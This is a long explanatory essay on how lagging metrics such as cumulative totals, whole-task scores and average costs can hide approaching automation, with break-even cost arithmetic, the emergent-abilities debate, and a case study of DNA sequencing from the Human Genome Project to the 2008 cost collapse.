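# When Lagging Progress Metrics Mislead Forecasters About the Automation of Research

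## How a progress measure can stand still while automation approaches

Forecasts about the automation of research estimate when machines will take over work that scientists and engineers now do, and how much cheaper or faster that work will become. Most rely on a measure of progress, such as the amount of finished output, the average cost of a unit, or the score on a standard test. These measures can stay flat for years and then change a lot in a short time. In DNA sequencing, the measures were the running total of finished genome and the price per base. In protein structure prediction, the measure was a score for whole structures, and part of the task was the smaller problem of predicting which parts of the protein chain touch. In chip design, it was average output per engineer, which covers many separate steps, including logic synthesis (turning a description of a circuit's behaviour into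 gates). Forecasters now face the same difficulty with AI systems that do machine learning research and with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

### Terms

A research task is work whose result someone can accept or reject, such as reading a stretch of DNA, predicting the shape of one protein or running one training experiment. A task is automated when a machine produces the result and people at most assign the work and check it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, treats the field as a continuous range of tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. The model also separates the share of tasks that AI can do at all from AI's output per unit of computing power, two things that people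 often conflate when they talk about automation.

A task's cost curve plots the cost of one unit of its output over time. A cost collapse is a fall in that cost, much faster than the earlier trend, after a new method replaces the old one. A lagging metric moves only after the change a forecaster wants to foresee, and an early signal moves before the lagging metric does. Both labels are relative, since the share of attempts in which a machine succeeds changes after the accuracy of its individual steps but before the price customers pay.

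A measure misled a forecaster if the forecast based on it was wrong and better evidence was available at the time. When a change surprises everyone, the choice of measure is not at fault. Sometimes a measure is flat because nothing is about to happen, and a forecaster who trusts it is right. The opposite mistake is a false alarm, in which early signals appear but costs do not collapse within the expected time.

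A progress measure can lag in four ways. A count of accumulated output adds this year's work to that of all earlier years, so a sharp rise in the yearly rate barely moves the total at first. A cost measure that covers only the technology in use leaves out a new method until somebody switches to it. A score for completing the whole task gives no credit for getting most of it right. An average over many tasks dilutes a steep fall in the cost of a few. If 100 tasks cost $1,000 each and 5 of them fall to $350, the average falls by about 3 percent.

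### The break-even point

A little arithmetic shows when the price of the technology in use will start to move. Suppose that a person completes a task at cost H. A machine attempt costs a, and finding out whether its result is acceptable costs r, the checking cost. The machine succeeds with probability p, and when it fails a person does the whole task over. Every task then costs a + r, and a fraction 1 − p of tasks cost a further H. The expected cost of trying the machine first is

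a + r + (1 − p)H.

Using people alone costs H. The machine pays only if a + r + (1 − p)H is less than H, which rearranges to

p > (a + r)/H.

The right-hand side is the break-even point. On average the machine saves pH of human work, and that saving has to cover the attempt and the check.

Suppose a task costs H = $1,000 when a person does it, and trying a machine first adds a + r = $50 + $200 = $250. If the machine fails, the person still has to do the task, so trying it first saves money only when it succeeds more than 25 percent of the time. At a 2 percent success rate, trying the machine first costs $1,230 on average, so nobody does, and the observed cost of the task is $1,000. At 24 percent, trying it first costs $1,010, so the observed cost is still $1,000 even though the machine is twelve times as likely to succeed. At 90 percent, the observed cost falls to $350.

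*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a framework for comparing language models by cost, builds this behaviour into its central definition, which sets the cost of a correct answer at the lowest expected cost among all available models and a human expert. This measure suits a buyer, but it can hide progress from a forecaster because it equals the human price until a machine undercuts it. The better number for a forecaster to watch is the cost of trying the machine first, although nobody pays it yet. In the example, that cost fell from $1,230 to $1,010 while the market price stayed the same.

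OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates these quantities for office work. Professionals in 44 occupations compared AI models' work on 220 tasks with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. On average, a task took $361 of professional time and a review took $86. The models cost less than a dollar per task, so the break-even point is roughly the review cost divided by the cost of the professional's time, or about 24 percent.

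| Model | Share of comparisons won | Cost of people alone, divided by cost of trying the model once first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.18 |

A ratio below one means that using the model raises the total cost. GPT-4o's ratio was below one even though its attempts, before counting review and repair, were more than 5,000 times cheaper than a professional's. The table also shows that savings are small even well past break-even, with a win rate of 39 percent saving about 15 percent.

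Retrying does not move the threshold. If attempts are independent and the user keeps trying until one passes, the expected number of attempts is 1/p and the expected cost is (a + r)/p, which is below H exactly when p exceeds (a + r)/H. Retrying does change how quickly the expected cost falls as p rises past that point. At p = 0.5 in the worked example, the expected cost is $750 for one attempt followed by a person if it fails, and $500 for retrying until success.

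Under the formula, even a machine that never fails costs a + r, or $250 in the example, and most of that is checking. A large fall in cost therefore requires cheap checks as well as good attempts, and cheaper checks can cause one even if the machine doesn't change. If r falls from $200 to $20, the break-even point drops from 0.25 to 0.07. A forecaster who tracks only success rates would miss this. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) notes that experts who must review every output still spend time on every task. It proposes having experts judge outputs on a set of pilot tasks, using their judgments to set a threshold, and releasing answers that pass it without further human review, so that only the remaining tasks go to an expert.

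### Tasks with many steps

So far p has climbed without explanation. Many research tasks consist of a series of steps, each of which has to come out right. If a task has ten steps, and the machine gets each one right with probability q independently of the others, then

p = q^10.

This crosses 0.25 when q is about 0.87. Suppose q starts at 0.50 and rises by five percentage points every year, with the same costs as before. The result is as follows.

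| Year | Accuracy per step (q) | Success on whole task (p) | Cost of trying the machine first | Cost observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% | $1,249 | $1,000 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.6% | $1,244 | $1,000 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 2.8% | $1,222 | $1,000 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 10.7% | $1,143 | $1,000 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 19.7% | $1,053 | $1,000 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 34.9% | $901 | $901 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 59.9% | $651 | $651 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% | $250 | $250 |

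The observed cost stays flat for seven years, then falls by three quarters over the next three, although no breakthrough took place in year 8. Two lags combine to produce this pattern, because the whole-task score hides progress in the steps and the market price hides progress in the whole-task score. When step accuracy (q) is near 0.5, raising it by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to whole-task success, while near 0.9 it adds nearly 4. Someone who knew the number of steps, the trend in q and the costs could have predicted the year of the crossing well in advance. These are hard to know, and a forecaster would know the costs only after thinking to check them.

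A component score such as step accuracy can also mislead forecasters, who may read its flattening near 100 percent as a slowdown. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest task a machine can finish with probability s, which is ln(s)/ln(q) steps at step accuracy q. For even odds of finishing, a step accuracy of 0.90 allows about 7 steps, 0.99 allows 69, and 0.999 allows 693. The move from 99 to 99.9 percent looks small on a test made of short questions, but it allows tasks ten times as long.

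In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out that a score capped at 100 percent has to level off, whatever the underlying ability does, but the same results can keep rising when expressed as the number of nines of reliability (99 percent, 99.9 percent and so on). They imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants high accuracy within each interval, while the other wants the agent to do the longest tasks it can at a tolerable error rate. As agents improve, the first engineer notices less and less difference between models, but the second continues to notice it. The right measure depends on what the work is for.

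The same model can use time instead of steps. The evaluation group METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early data fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute of that time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate. A system that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks, which is also the break-even rate in the example above. It would reach 80 percent only on tasks of about 20 minutes.

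### The dispute over emergent abilities

Machine learning researchers have argued about curves of this shape since 2022, when several papers reported that language models had "emergent abilities", which were absent from small models and appeared abruptly and without warning in large ones. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the abruptness often came from the scoring rule. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As models grow, the probability of getting a single token right rises smoothly. If the test gives a point only when all L tokens of an answer are right, the score is roughly that probability raised to the power L. The score therefore stays near zero before it rises sharply, as in the ten-step task, with tokens in place of steps.

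"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of scoring rule, using GPT-3 models of different sizes doing multiplication and addition. The ability to handle longer problems appeared suddenly when answers had to match exactly, but improved gradually with model size when the same answers were scored by how many tokens were wrong. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other only when the model puts the highest probability on the correct option.

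The researchers also argue that the size of the test matters. Small models had seemed wholly unable to do the sums, but when the researchers generated more test questions, every model scored above chance. Part of a plateau may therefore appear only because the test has too few questions. For example, a machine in year 0 of the table succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

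Later researchers accepted this mechanism but disputed how much it explains. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and plotted their test results against training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On four of twelve tests, including a broad examination with four options per question, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The threshold remained when they replaced right-or-wrong marking with the probability the model gave to the correct option. The Brier score, another smooth measure, improved before the threshold, but they argue that this need not reflect skill at the task.

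The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also objected to the statistics. On some tasks, including modular arithmetic, jumps persist under the gentler measures. The formula that Schaeffer and his co-authors used to detect emergence can also miss an obvious case. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get an emergence score of 8.5, which is below the threshold. For multiple-choice tests, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found a further complication. Whether a model picks the right answer also depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong option, and that fluctuates as models grow.

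Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagreed with both camps. They trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer sums and one that had not. The clusters remained under a continuous score, so the leap from one to the other is real. But the probability of landing in the successful cluster mostly rose gradually with model size. Researchers usually train only one model at each size because of cost, so they see a jump at the size where success becomes the typical outcome, even though some runs at smaller sizes would have succeeded.

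By November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the choice of metric explains some reported sharp transitions, but that such transitions also appear in continuous metrics, in losses on single examples and inside the models themselves. For forecasting, distinguishing the two kinds of case matters more than counting them. If the scoring rule produced the jump, finer scores on the same outputs would have shown progress all along, and a forecaster who relied on exact matches was misled in the strict sense. If the model actually performs at chance until some threshold, rescoring its answers would not have helped.

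Looking inside the model may still reveal progress that its performance doesn't show. Barez and colleagues review grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples, performs near chance on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly generalises. Measures of the network's internal workings show the general solution forming gradually throughout the plateau. But researchers found these measures by taking the finished network apart, identifying the mechanism, and then looking for it in earlier saved copies. Nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning is retrospective in this way, so it fails the second half of the test for "misled" because nobody had it at the time.

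### Bottlenecks

Averages hide sudden changes inside models too. Barez and colleagues describe a language model whose ability to use earlier text improved sharply during a short part of training, while its overall loss showed only a small bump. In a research project, the average also lags because the tasks depend on one another.

Let a project take time T, and let a share s of that time go to work that a machine can make k times as fast. The accelerated part now takes sT/k and the rest still takes (1 − s)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

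speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k).

However large k becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − s). The part that has not become faster is the bottleneck. This argument goes back to a 1967 paper by Amdahl on computers that split work among processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI and treats the novel part of a job as the part that is hard to speed up.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), an analysis of AI in hardware design, gives an example. If generating a candidate design takes 20 percent of a project's time and a machine does it 20 times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.235 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast generator would raise that to only 1.25. A forecast extrapolated from an impressive demonstration of the generator would be wrong. In this case the slow measure, projects finished per year, is accurate.

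The same formula can produce a late surge. If the machines are very fast, automating half of the work doubles the overall speed, automating 90 percent multiplies it by 10, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 100. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, so a field can automate tasks for decades with modest effects on total output, then accelerate when the final bottleneck is automated. Automation can also stop at 90 percent. Forecasters can't tell from the formula which will happen, because that depends on whether machines can learn the remaining tasks.

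The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two difficulties in AI research that current tests leave out and that may account for the remaining share of the work. Researchers have to work with ambiguous goals, and they often wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model. Better code does little to shorten that wait.

Real projects can speed up more or less than the formula predicts. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists among its assumptions a fixed division between the part that speeds up and the part that does not. That division rarely stays fixed in practice, because people do more of a step when it becomes nearly effortless. A team that can generate a thousand candidate designs with the effort ten once took may need less skill in choosing which ten to try, or it may have more candidates than it can check. Gustafson made the more hopeful version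 of this point about computers in 1988, arguing that users with faster machines tend to take on larger problems, so the fixed part becomes a smaller share of the work.

### Where the model fails

Independence is the weakest assumption in the arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that tokens are not independent, but defend the assumption as an approximation that reproduces the published curves. For whole tasks, the assumption is far from true. METR runs each AI system several times on the same task, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call the assumption that these runs are independent "certainly wrong". Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports their finding that all the runs agree in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent.

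Correlated failures make retrying less worthwhile, since a machine that has failed a task once will probably fail it again. But they also mean that the price can start to fall before the average success rate reaches the formula's break-even point, provided that people can tell in advance which tasks the machine will solve. Suppose that a machine always solves 20 percent of tasks and never solves the others. In the worked example, an average success rate of 0.2 is too low for the machine to save money if it tries every task. If people send it only the tasks it can solve, the average cost over all tasks falls from $1,000 to $850.

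Steps within a task also influence each other. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of numbers and a series of instructions to look some up and keep a running sum. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the best of them, when not allowed to reason first, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. Accuracy per step declined as the task went on, and it declined faster when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier answers. Models that reason before they answer did not show this sensitivity to past mistakes. Zhao found a related effect in four experiments on two openly available reasoning models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. Most of this effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. A value of q measured on short tasks is therefore likely to be too high for long ones,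 and a forecast that raises it to the tenth power will place the crossing too early.

Ord withdrew the claim of a constant failure rate in 2026, writing, as Zhao reports, that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on." Zhao argues that this conclusion is no safer than the old one. If some tasks are harder than others, agents tend to fail the hard ones early, leaving mostly easier ones, so the pooled failure rate falls even when the rate within each task is constant. Plots of success against task length cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, estimate that the move from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the move from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

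Undetected errors raise the break-even point. The formula assumes that a check costing r catches every failure. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the probability of catching an error instead depends on the effort put into checking, so a cheaper check misses more mistakes. If the $200 check in the worked example catches 90 percent of failures, and each missed failure does $10,000 of damage, an average failure costs 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $10,000, or $1,900, and the break-even point rises from 0.25 to about 0.61. In the ten-step task, the required q rises from 0.87 to 0.95. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings leave out catastrophic mistakes, and graders classed roughly 3 percent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic. Fields with cheap and decisive checks should therefore reach a cost collapse at lower success rates than fields where wrong results are hard to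 detect.

Finally, buyers do not all switch as soon as a machine becomes cheaper. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread because firms had to change their procedures and governments their rules. They therefore class adoption rates and economic growth as "lagging indicators" of what AI can do. In the worked example, if one user in ten has adopted a machine that succeeds 90 percent of the time, those early users pay $350 per task, but the average across the field is still $935.

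## DNA sequencing: finished totals and the cost of machines already in use

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases, and sequencing means reading their order. The human genome, one full set of human DNA, is about 3 billion bases long. Laboratories kept good records of how much of it they had read and at what cost. On two occasions, a forecast that extended the trend in those records would have been badly wrong.

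In 1997 the running total of finished sequence suggested that the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the whole genome, was decades from completion. The project sped up by improving and enlarging a process that dated from the 1970s, and it finished less than six years later. The cost of sequencing a genome fell at a fairly steady rate for the six years before 2007, then fell over 900-fold in little more than four years when laboratories replaced that process.

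### The Human Genome Project in late 1997

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to finish in 2005. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, reviewed it in 1997. JASON (1997) reported that on 20 November public databases held about 80 Mb (million bases) of human sequence in unbroken stretches of at least 10,000 bases. That total had taken 20 years to accumulate, and 97.3 percent of the genome remained to be sequenced. However, half of the total had been added in the past six months.

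To finish on time, laboratories would have to average 400 Mb a year, or start at 50 Mb a year in fiscal year 1998 and double their output every 18 months for seven years. JASON noted that most observers thought this would take significant advances in technology. Cost was also an obstacle, since the project's best laboratories spent about $0.50 per base and the goal was less than $0.10.

A forecaster could have extended these figures in at least three ways. If laboratories went on adding 40 Mb every six months, or 80 Mb a year, the remaining 2,920 Mb would take about 36 years. If output followed the schedule that JASON said was necessary, the amount added after t years would be

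50 × (1.5/ln 2) × (2^(t/1.5) − 1) Mb,

which reaches 2,920 Mb after about 7.2 years. And if the total kept doubling every six months, as it just had, it would need log₂(3,000/80), or 5.2, more doublings, which would take about 2.6 years.

| Extrapolation from November 1997 | Completion | Finished total in mid-March 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 80 Mb a year | 2034 | 265 Mb |
| 50 Mb a year, doubling every 18 months | about the start of 2005 | 290 Mb |
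| Total doubling every six months | mid-2000 | 2,000 Mb |
| What happened | April 2003 | 571 Mb |

The completion date in the last row comes from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*. The total comes from Jared Roach, who began tallying the project as a graduate student. His web page supplied JASON's figures. His notes on the tally, Strategic Genomics' *Methods*, explain that he counted only finished human sequence and subtracted the estimated overlaps.

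Extrapolating at a constant rate gave a completion date that was wrong by three decades. JASON's schedule came much closer, although JASON offered it as a requirement, not a forecast, and by March 2000 laboratories had finished about twice as much sequence as it required. Extrapolating from a six-month doubling gave a finished total for March 2000 that was 3.5 times too high. Its completion date of about 1 July 2000 looks accurate because the project's leaders announced a draft of the genome at the White House on 26 June 2000, but the tally counted only finished sequence.

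One doubling is also very weak evidence for a trend. A total that goes from 40 to 80 Mb in six months fits exponential growth, but it fits a constant 80 Mb a year just as well, so the same two numbers support both the 2.6-year forecast and the 36-year one. A third count would have helped to distinguish them. *Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project* (Felsenfeld, Peterson and colleagues, 1999) cites a total of 84.4 Mb for February 1998, when a six-month doubling would have given about 110 Mb. Its next figure, from about a year later, is 227.2 Mb, which implies a doubling roughly every eight months. These tallies used different rules, so the comparison is rough.

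The earlier of the two counts behind the doubling was also weak. It was Roach's last count before November 1997, and it dates from 1 May, after changes to one database had forced him to use another with a poorer search engine. Strategic Genomics calls it the data point "of which I am least confident."

### What people expected at the time

When scientists first proposed the project in the mid-1980s, before the tally, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated that sequencing the genome would take 100 years. According to *Notes from a Revolution* in Issues in Science and Technology, that would have been about right if the technology had stayed as it was in 1985. The mistake was to assume that the rate of work would stay constant. The 36-year extrapolation rests on the same assumption, applied to a rate achieved with better equipment.

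By 1998 better-informed people were less pessimistic but still doubtful. That year Roach and a colleague, Trey Ideker, bet on how many bases would be finished, with at most one error in 10,000, by the end of 2005. According to Strategic Genomics' *When will the human genome project be complete?*, Ideker would pay Roach $1 if the count was below 2.6 billion, and Roach would pay Ideker $3 if it was above 2.8 billion. Nobody would pay if the count fell between those figures, which they regarded as about 90 percent completion.

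The two men set the stakes to approximate their shared view of the odds. A bet on these terms is fair when

$1 × P(below 2.6 billion) = $3 × P(above 2.8 billion),

so they thought a shortfall three times as likely as near-completion. Since the probabilities of the three outcomes add up to one, they gave near-completion at most a 25 percent chance. The final count was about 2.86 billion, and Roach paid the $3.

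Losing a bet at those odds does not prove the odds were wrong. Still, the result was more decisive than the narrow margin suggests. Strategic Genomics' *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?* explains that the genome turned out to be somewhat smaller than expected and that project leaders ruled some complex regions out of scope. Laboratories therefore had to finish about 98 percent of their eventual total to pass 2.8 billion. Roach knew the finished total as well as anyone, and it had not made him confident the project would meet its deadline.

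### Draft and finished sequence

The gap between the draft in June 2000 and the finished sequence in April 2003 comes from a difference in quality. The standard for finished sequence, as Felsenfeld and colleagues describe it, allowed no more than one error in 10,000 bases, and a stretch counted only if it was at least 30,000 bases long and had no gaps or ambiguities. For the draft, laboratories read each region only four or five times over, and the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) expected the pieces to average 10,000 to 20,000 bases. The aim was to cover about 90 percent of the genome.

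A draft sequence is often good enough for finding genes, but it is much less useful for studying small differences between people. Common single-base variants occur about once in 1,000 bases, and a sequence with more errors than that cannot be used to identify them reliably. Finishing also took a lot of work. JASON found that some centres spent up to half their effort assembling reads, closing gaps and sorting out repeated passages.

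About 20 percent of the genome met the finished standard when the leaders announced the draft, according to Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*. Laboratories finished the other 80 percent in less than three years, at an average of more than 700 Mb a year, about nine times the rate of late 1997.

The finished total lagged for two of the reasons given in the previous section: it added up all past work and did not count work that was nearly done. Other figures moved sooner, including the amount of unfinished sequence. At the start of 1999, the databases held 227.2 Mb of finished sequence and 152.7 Mb of unfinished sequence. By 24 September 1999, according to NHGRI, the total had reached 821 Mb, of which 428.6 Mb was finished. In about nine months, the unfinished part had grown by more than 150 percent and the finished part by less than 90 percent.

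JASON's review also put the world's large-scale sequencing capacity at roughly 100 Mb a year, not all of it for human DNA, and reported that a single new centre planned to grow from 57 Mb a year in 1998 to 250 Mb a year in 2001. Someone who relied on the constant rate was therefore misled in the strict sense, because the same document contained better evidence.

### What sped the project up

Laboratories used Sanger sequencing throughout the project. A laboratory first makes many copies of a short piece of DNA. An enzyme then builds new strands along these copies from ordinary bases mixed with a few altered ones, which carry a coloured dye and stop the strand from growing. An altered base can go in at any position, so the new strands come in every length, and the colour of each strand shows its last base.

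An electric field then pulls the strands through a gel. Short strands move fastest, so the strands come out in order of length, with each strand one base longer than the last. A detector records the colours as they pass, and their order gives the order of the bases. In 1997 one read covered at most 700 to 800 bases. Laboratories therefore broke the genome into overlapping pieces, read each piece, and used computers to assemble the reads.

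JASON listed the time and labour of preparing and running gels among the method's main drawbacks. Capillary machines, which arrived at the end of the 1990s, sent the strands through thin tubes instead of slabs of gel and needed much less attention from staff. *Notes from a Revolution* estimates that the project would have taken many more years without them. But Francis Collins, who directed NHGRI, recalls in *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (2001) that the machines worked poorly for their first few months, and that by September 1999 the project had fallen well behind its May projections. By January 2000 the centres were together reading 1,000 bases a second, day and night.

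The effect of competition is harder to judge. In the spring of 1998 a company, soon known as Celera Genomics, told the public project that it would sequence the genome by itself. It planned to break up the whole genome at once, read the pieces at random and reassemble them with software. It expected to have a complete genome to sell by 2001. Leaders of the public project at first dismissed the likely product as a rough draft full of gaps. As Smaglik reported in *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*, they then announced a working draft of their own.

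In the summer of 1998, before draft sequencing was adopted, each public centre tested it by sequencing a region to both draft and finished standards. Biologists who tried the drafts found them useful, though less so than finished sequence. The October 1998 plan promised a draft by the end of 2001 and a finished genome by 2003.

Participants disagree about what Celera changed. Collins grants that competition was an added incentive but calls it "misguided" to think that the gains in speed depended on it. *Notes from a Revolution* argues that the project would probably have finished later without Celera. Bob Waterston, who ran one of the largest public centres, gave equal weight to new machines and Celera's announcement in a talk that Russo described in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*. Celera's clearest effect was on the public project's goal. The project had promised only finished sequence,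 but within months of the announcement it was giving priority to a lower standard that it could reach much sooner.

Higher spending also contributed to the rise in output. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, lists the institute's payments to each sequencing centre, which total $23 million in 1996, about $43 million in 1997, $130 million in 1999 and $150 million in 2000. Spending in 2000 was therefore about 3.5 times what it had been in 1997. The public databases grew from 1 billion bases in November 1999 to 2 billion in March 2000, nearly 40 times the rate of late 1997. Dividing this increase by the increase in spending leaves a factor of about 11, which combines cheaper sequencing with a lower standard, since most of the new sequence was draft, and with additional money from other funders.

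Cost per base fell only moderately during the project. Wetterstrand and LoTempio put the cost of the finished sequence at $450 million, or about 16 cents a base, and Guyer and colleagues put it below 9 cents a base. These estimates are three to six times lower than JASON's figure of 50 cents from more than five years earlier.

Collins made a much better forecast than any extrapolation of the finished total by starting from one component of the work, the number of reads the sequencing centres could produce. In February 1999, less than 15 percent of the genome had been sequenced. Collins estimated that the five largest centres could soon produce up to 36 million reads a year. At 500 bases per read and a 75 percent success rate, that comes to 13.5 billion bases a year, enough to cover the genome 4.5 times, about what a draft needed. He therefore proposed completing the draft by the spring of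 2000, some 18 months ahead of plan, and the centres announced it in June 2000.

This was partly a plan, since Collins controlled much of the money, and it could easily have failed. Some centres had to expand tenfold within months, and in the project's experience, attempts to grow more than two- or threefold in a year had almost never worked.

### How massively parallel sequencing works

By 2003 Sanger sequencing was highly automated, but each read still needed its own reaction and its own path through a capillary, so Sanger machines could handle at most hundreds of reads at a time. The machines that replaced them read millions of pieces of DNA at once on a single surface, an approach called massively parallel sequencing.

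The company 454 Life Sciences built the first of these machines to reach the market. Its process first broke the DNA into short fragments and attached each one to a tiny bead. Each bead sat in its own droplet of water in oil, where an enzyme copied the fragment until the copies coated the bead. The beads then went into wells etched into the end of a fibre-optic slide. The slide had 1.6 million wells, according to Carlson (2005), in *454's Microfabricated Pyrosequencer*.

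The machine next washed one of the four bases across the slide. Wherever that base was the next one needed, an enzyme added it to the growing strand, and a chain of reactions ending with a firefly enzyme gave off light. A camera recorded which wells lit up. The machine then rinsed the slide and repeated the process with the next base. Each wash extended the reads in a great many wells for the price of one dose of chemicals.

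Other designs changed the chemistry but kept this principle. Solexa, which Illumina later bought, grew clusters of identical fragments on glass and added bases with coloured dyes. NHGRI's *The Road to the $1000 Genome* (2010) compares the two generations. In 2004 a good draft of a human-sized genome took 100 Sanger machines three to four months and cost about $10 million. In 2010 one of the new machines could sequence a human genome in about a week for roughly $20,000.

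The new reads were shorter, which made them harder to put together. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* gives average lengths of 500 to 600 bases for Sanger reads, 300 to 400 for 454 reads and 75 to 150 for Illumina reads. To compensate, laboratories read each part of the genome more times. The institute assumed that a Sanger genome needed 6-fold coverage, a 454 genome 10-fold and an Illumina genome 30-fold.

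This sets a break-even point like the one in the previous section. An Illumina machine had to produce five times as much sequence as a Sanger machine for the same genome, so it saved money only if each base cost less than a fifth as much. Until the cost per base fell that far, the machine could improve a great deal without giving a large centre any reason to switch.

### The cost collapse of 2008

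From 2001 NHGRI collected cost reports from the sequencing centres it funded and used them to estimate the cost of a human-sized genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio give the full series. The cost was $95.3 million in September 2001 and $7.15 million in October 2007. That is a 13-fold fall in 73 months, or a halving about every 19.5 months. If the trend had continued, the cost t months after October 2007 would have been

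$7.15 million × 2^(−t/19.5).

| Date | Reported cost | Cost on the 2001–2007 trend | Trend divided by reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | $342,502 | $4.7 million | 14 |
| October 2009 | $70,333 | $3.1 million | 43 |
| January 2012 | $7,666 | $1.2 million | about 150 |
| April 2015 | $4,211 | $290,000 | 70 |
| May 2022 | $562 | $14,400 | 26 |

At the old rate, the cost would not have reached $7,666 until late 2023, so the new machines brought that price forward by almost 12 years.

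Before the break, cost fell 13-fold in six years, which is fast by most standards, but the fall had slowed. Cost halved about every 16 months between September 2001 and January 2005, and about every 25 months from then until October 2007. A forecaster who gave more weight to recent data would therefore have done worse, predicting about $1.8 million for January 2012. The slowdown was evidence about Sanger sequencing, but it revealed very little about the method that was about to replace it.

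Funding partly explains the surge of 1999 but not the break. The institute paid sequencing centres about $124 million in 2007 and $123 million in 2008. Yet in the three months to October 2008, the centres produced nearly three times as much sequence as they had in all the years up to October 2007.

Part of the abruptness comes from how the costs were recorded. The figures up to October 2007 are all for Sanger machines, and those from January 2008 are all for the new ones. Since 2005 the institute had asked its centres to report the number and type of their machines, and it often collected data on new platforms before they entered production. But its rules classed the testing of a new platform as "radical" technology development and left the cost of that testing out of the series. A centre could therefore have a new machine that improved every few months without affecting the published cost.

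This lag arises when a cost measure covers only the technology in use. It explains the sharp corner in the curve, but not the size of the fall. Between January 2008 and January 2012 the series covers only new machines, and the cost still fell 400-fold.

The size of the fall also depends on how the institute estimated the cost of a genome. It multiplied the average cost of a million bases by the size of the genome and the assumed coverage. Because assumed coverage rose from 6-fold to 30-fold, the cost of raw sequence fell more than 4,600-fold between October 2007 and January 2012, five times as much as the cost of a genome.

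The later figures are also for an easier task, since they assume that laboratories can align short reads to the existing human genome. A species without such a reference would need more coverage. The series also excludes assembly and interpretation, so it tracks the cost of reading DNA, not the cost of a completed study.

People close to the new machines described an even faster fall. Kurzweil Library's *Dawn of Low-Price Mapping Could Broaden DNA Uses* (2008) reports that the Harvard geneticist George Church said in October 2008 that the cost of sequencing had dropped tenfold every year for four years. That would be a 10,000-fold fall, whereas the institute's series shows a 54-fold fall over the same period. The same item reports that Complete Genomics planned to charge $5,000 per genome from 2009. The institute's figure did not drop below $5,000 until January 2014. A company's announced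 price differs from a public centre's average cost, and it may not cover the company's own costs. But these numbers show that the cheapest offer can be far below the average cost.

### What was public before the break

The series first included the new machines in the report for the quarter ending in January 2008. Several signs of the change had been public for years by then.

| Signal | First public | Lead over January 2008 |
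|---|---|---|
| NHGRI concept papers for two technology programmes | May 2003 | 4 years 8 months |
| Grants for $100,000 and $1,000 genomes | October 2004 | 3 years 3 months |
| Papers from 454 Life Sciences and Church's laboratory | July and August 2005 | about 2 years 6 months |
| 454's first commercial machine | 2005 | more than 2 years |
| Solexa's first commercial machine | 2006 | more than 1 year |

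NHGRI's *$1,000 Genome Program*, a history of the institute's funding, gives the date of the concept papers. On their own, these papers showed only that the institute wanted cheaper sequencing.

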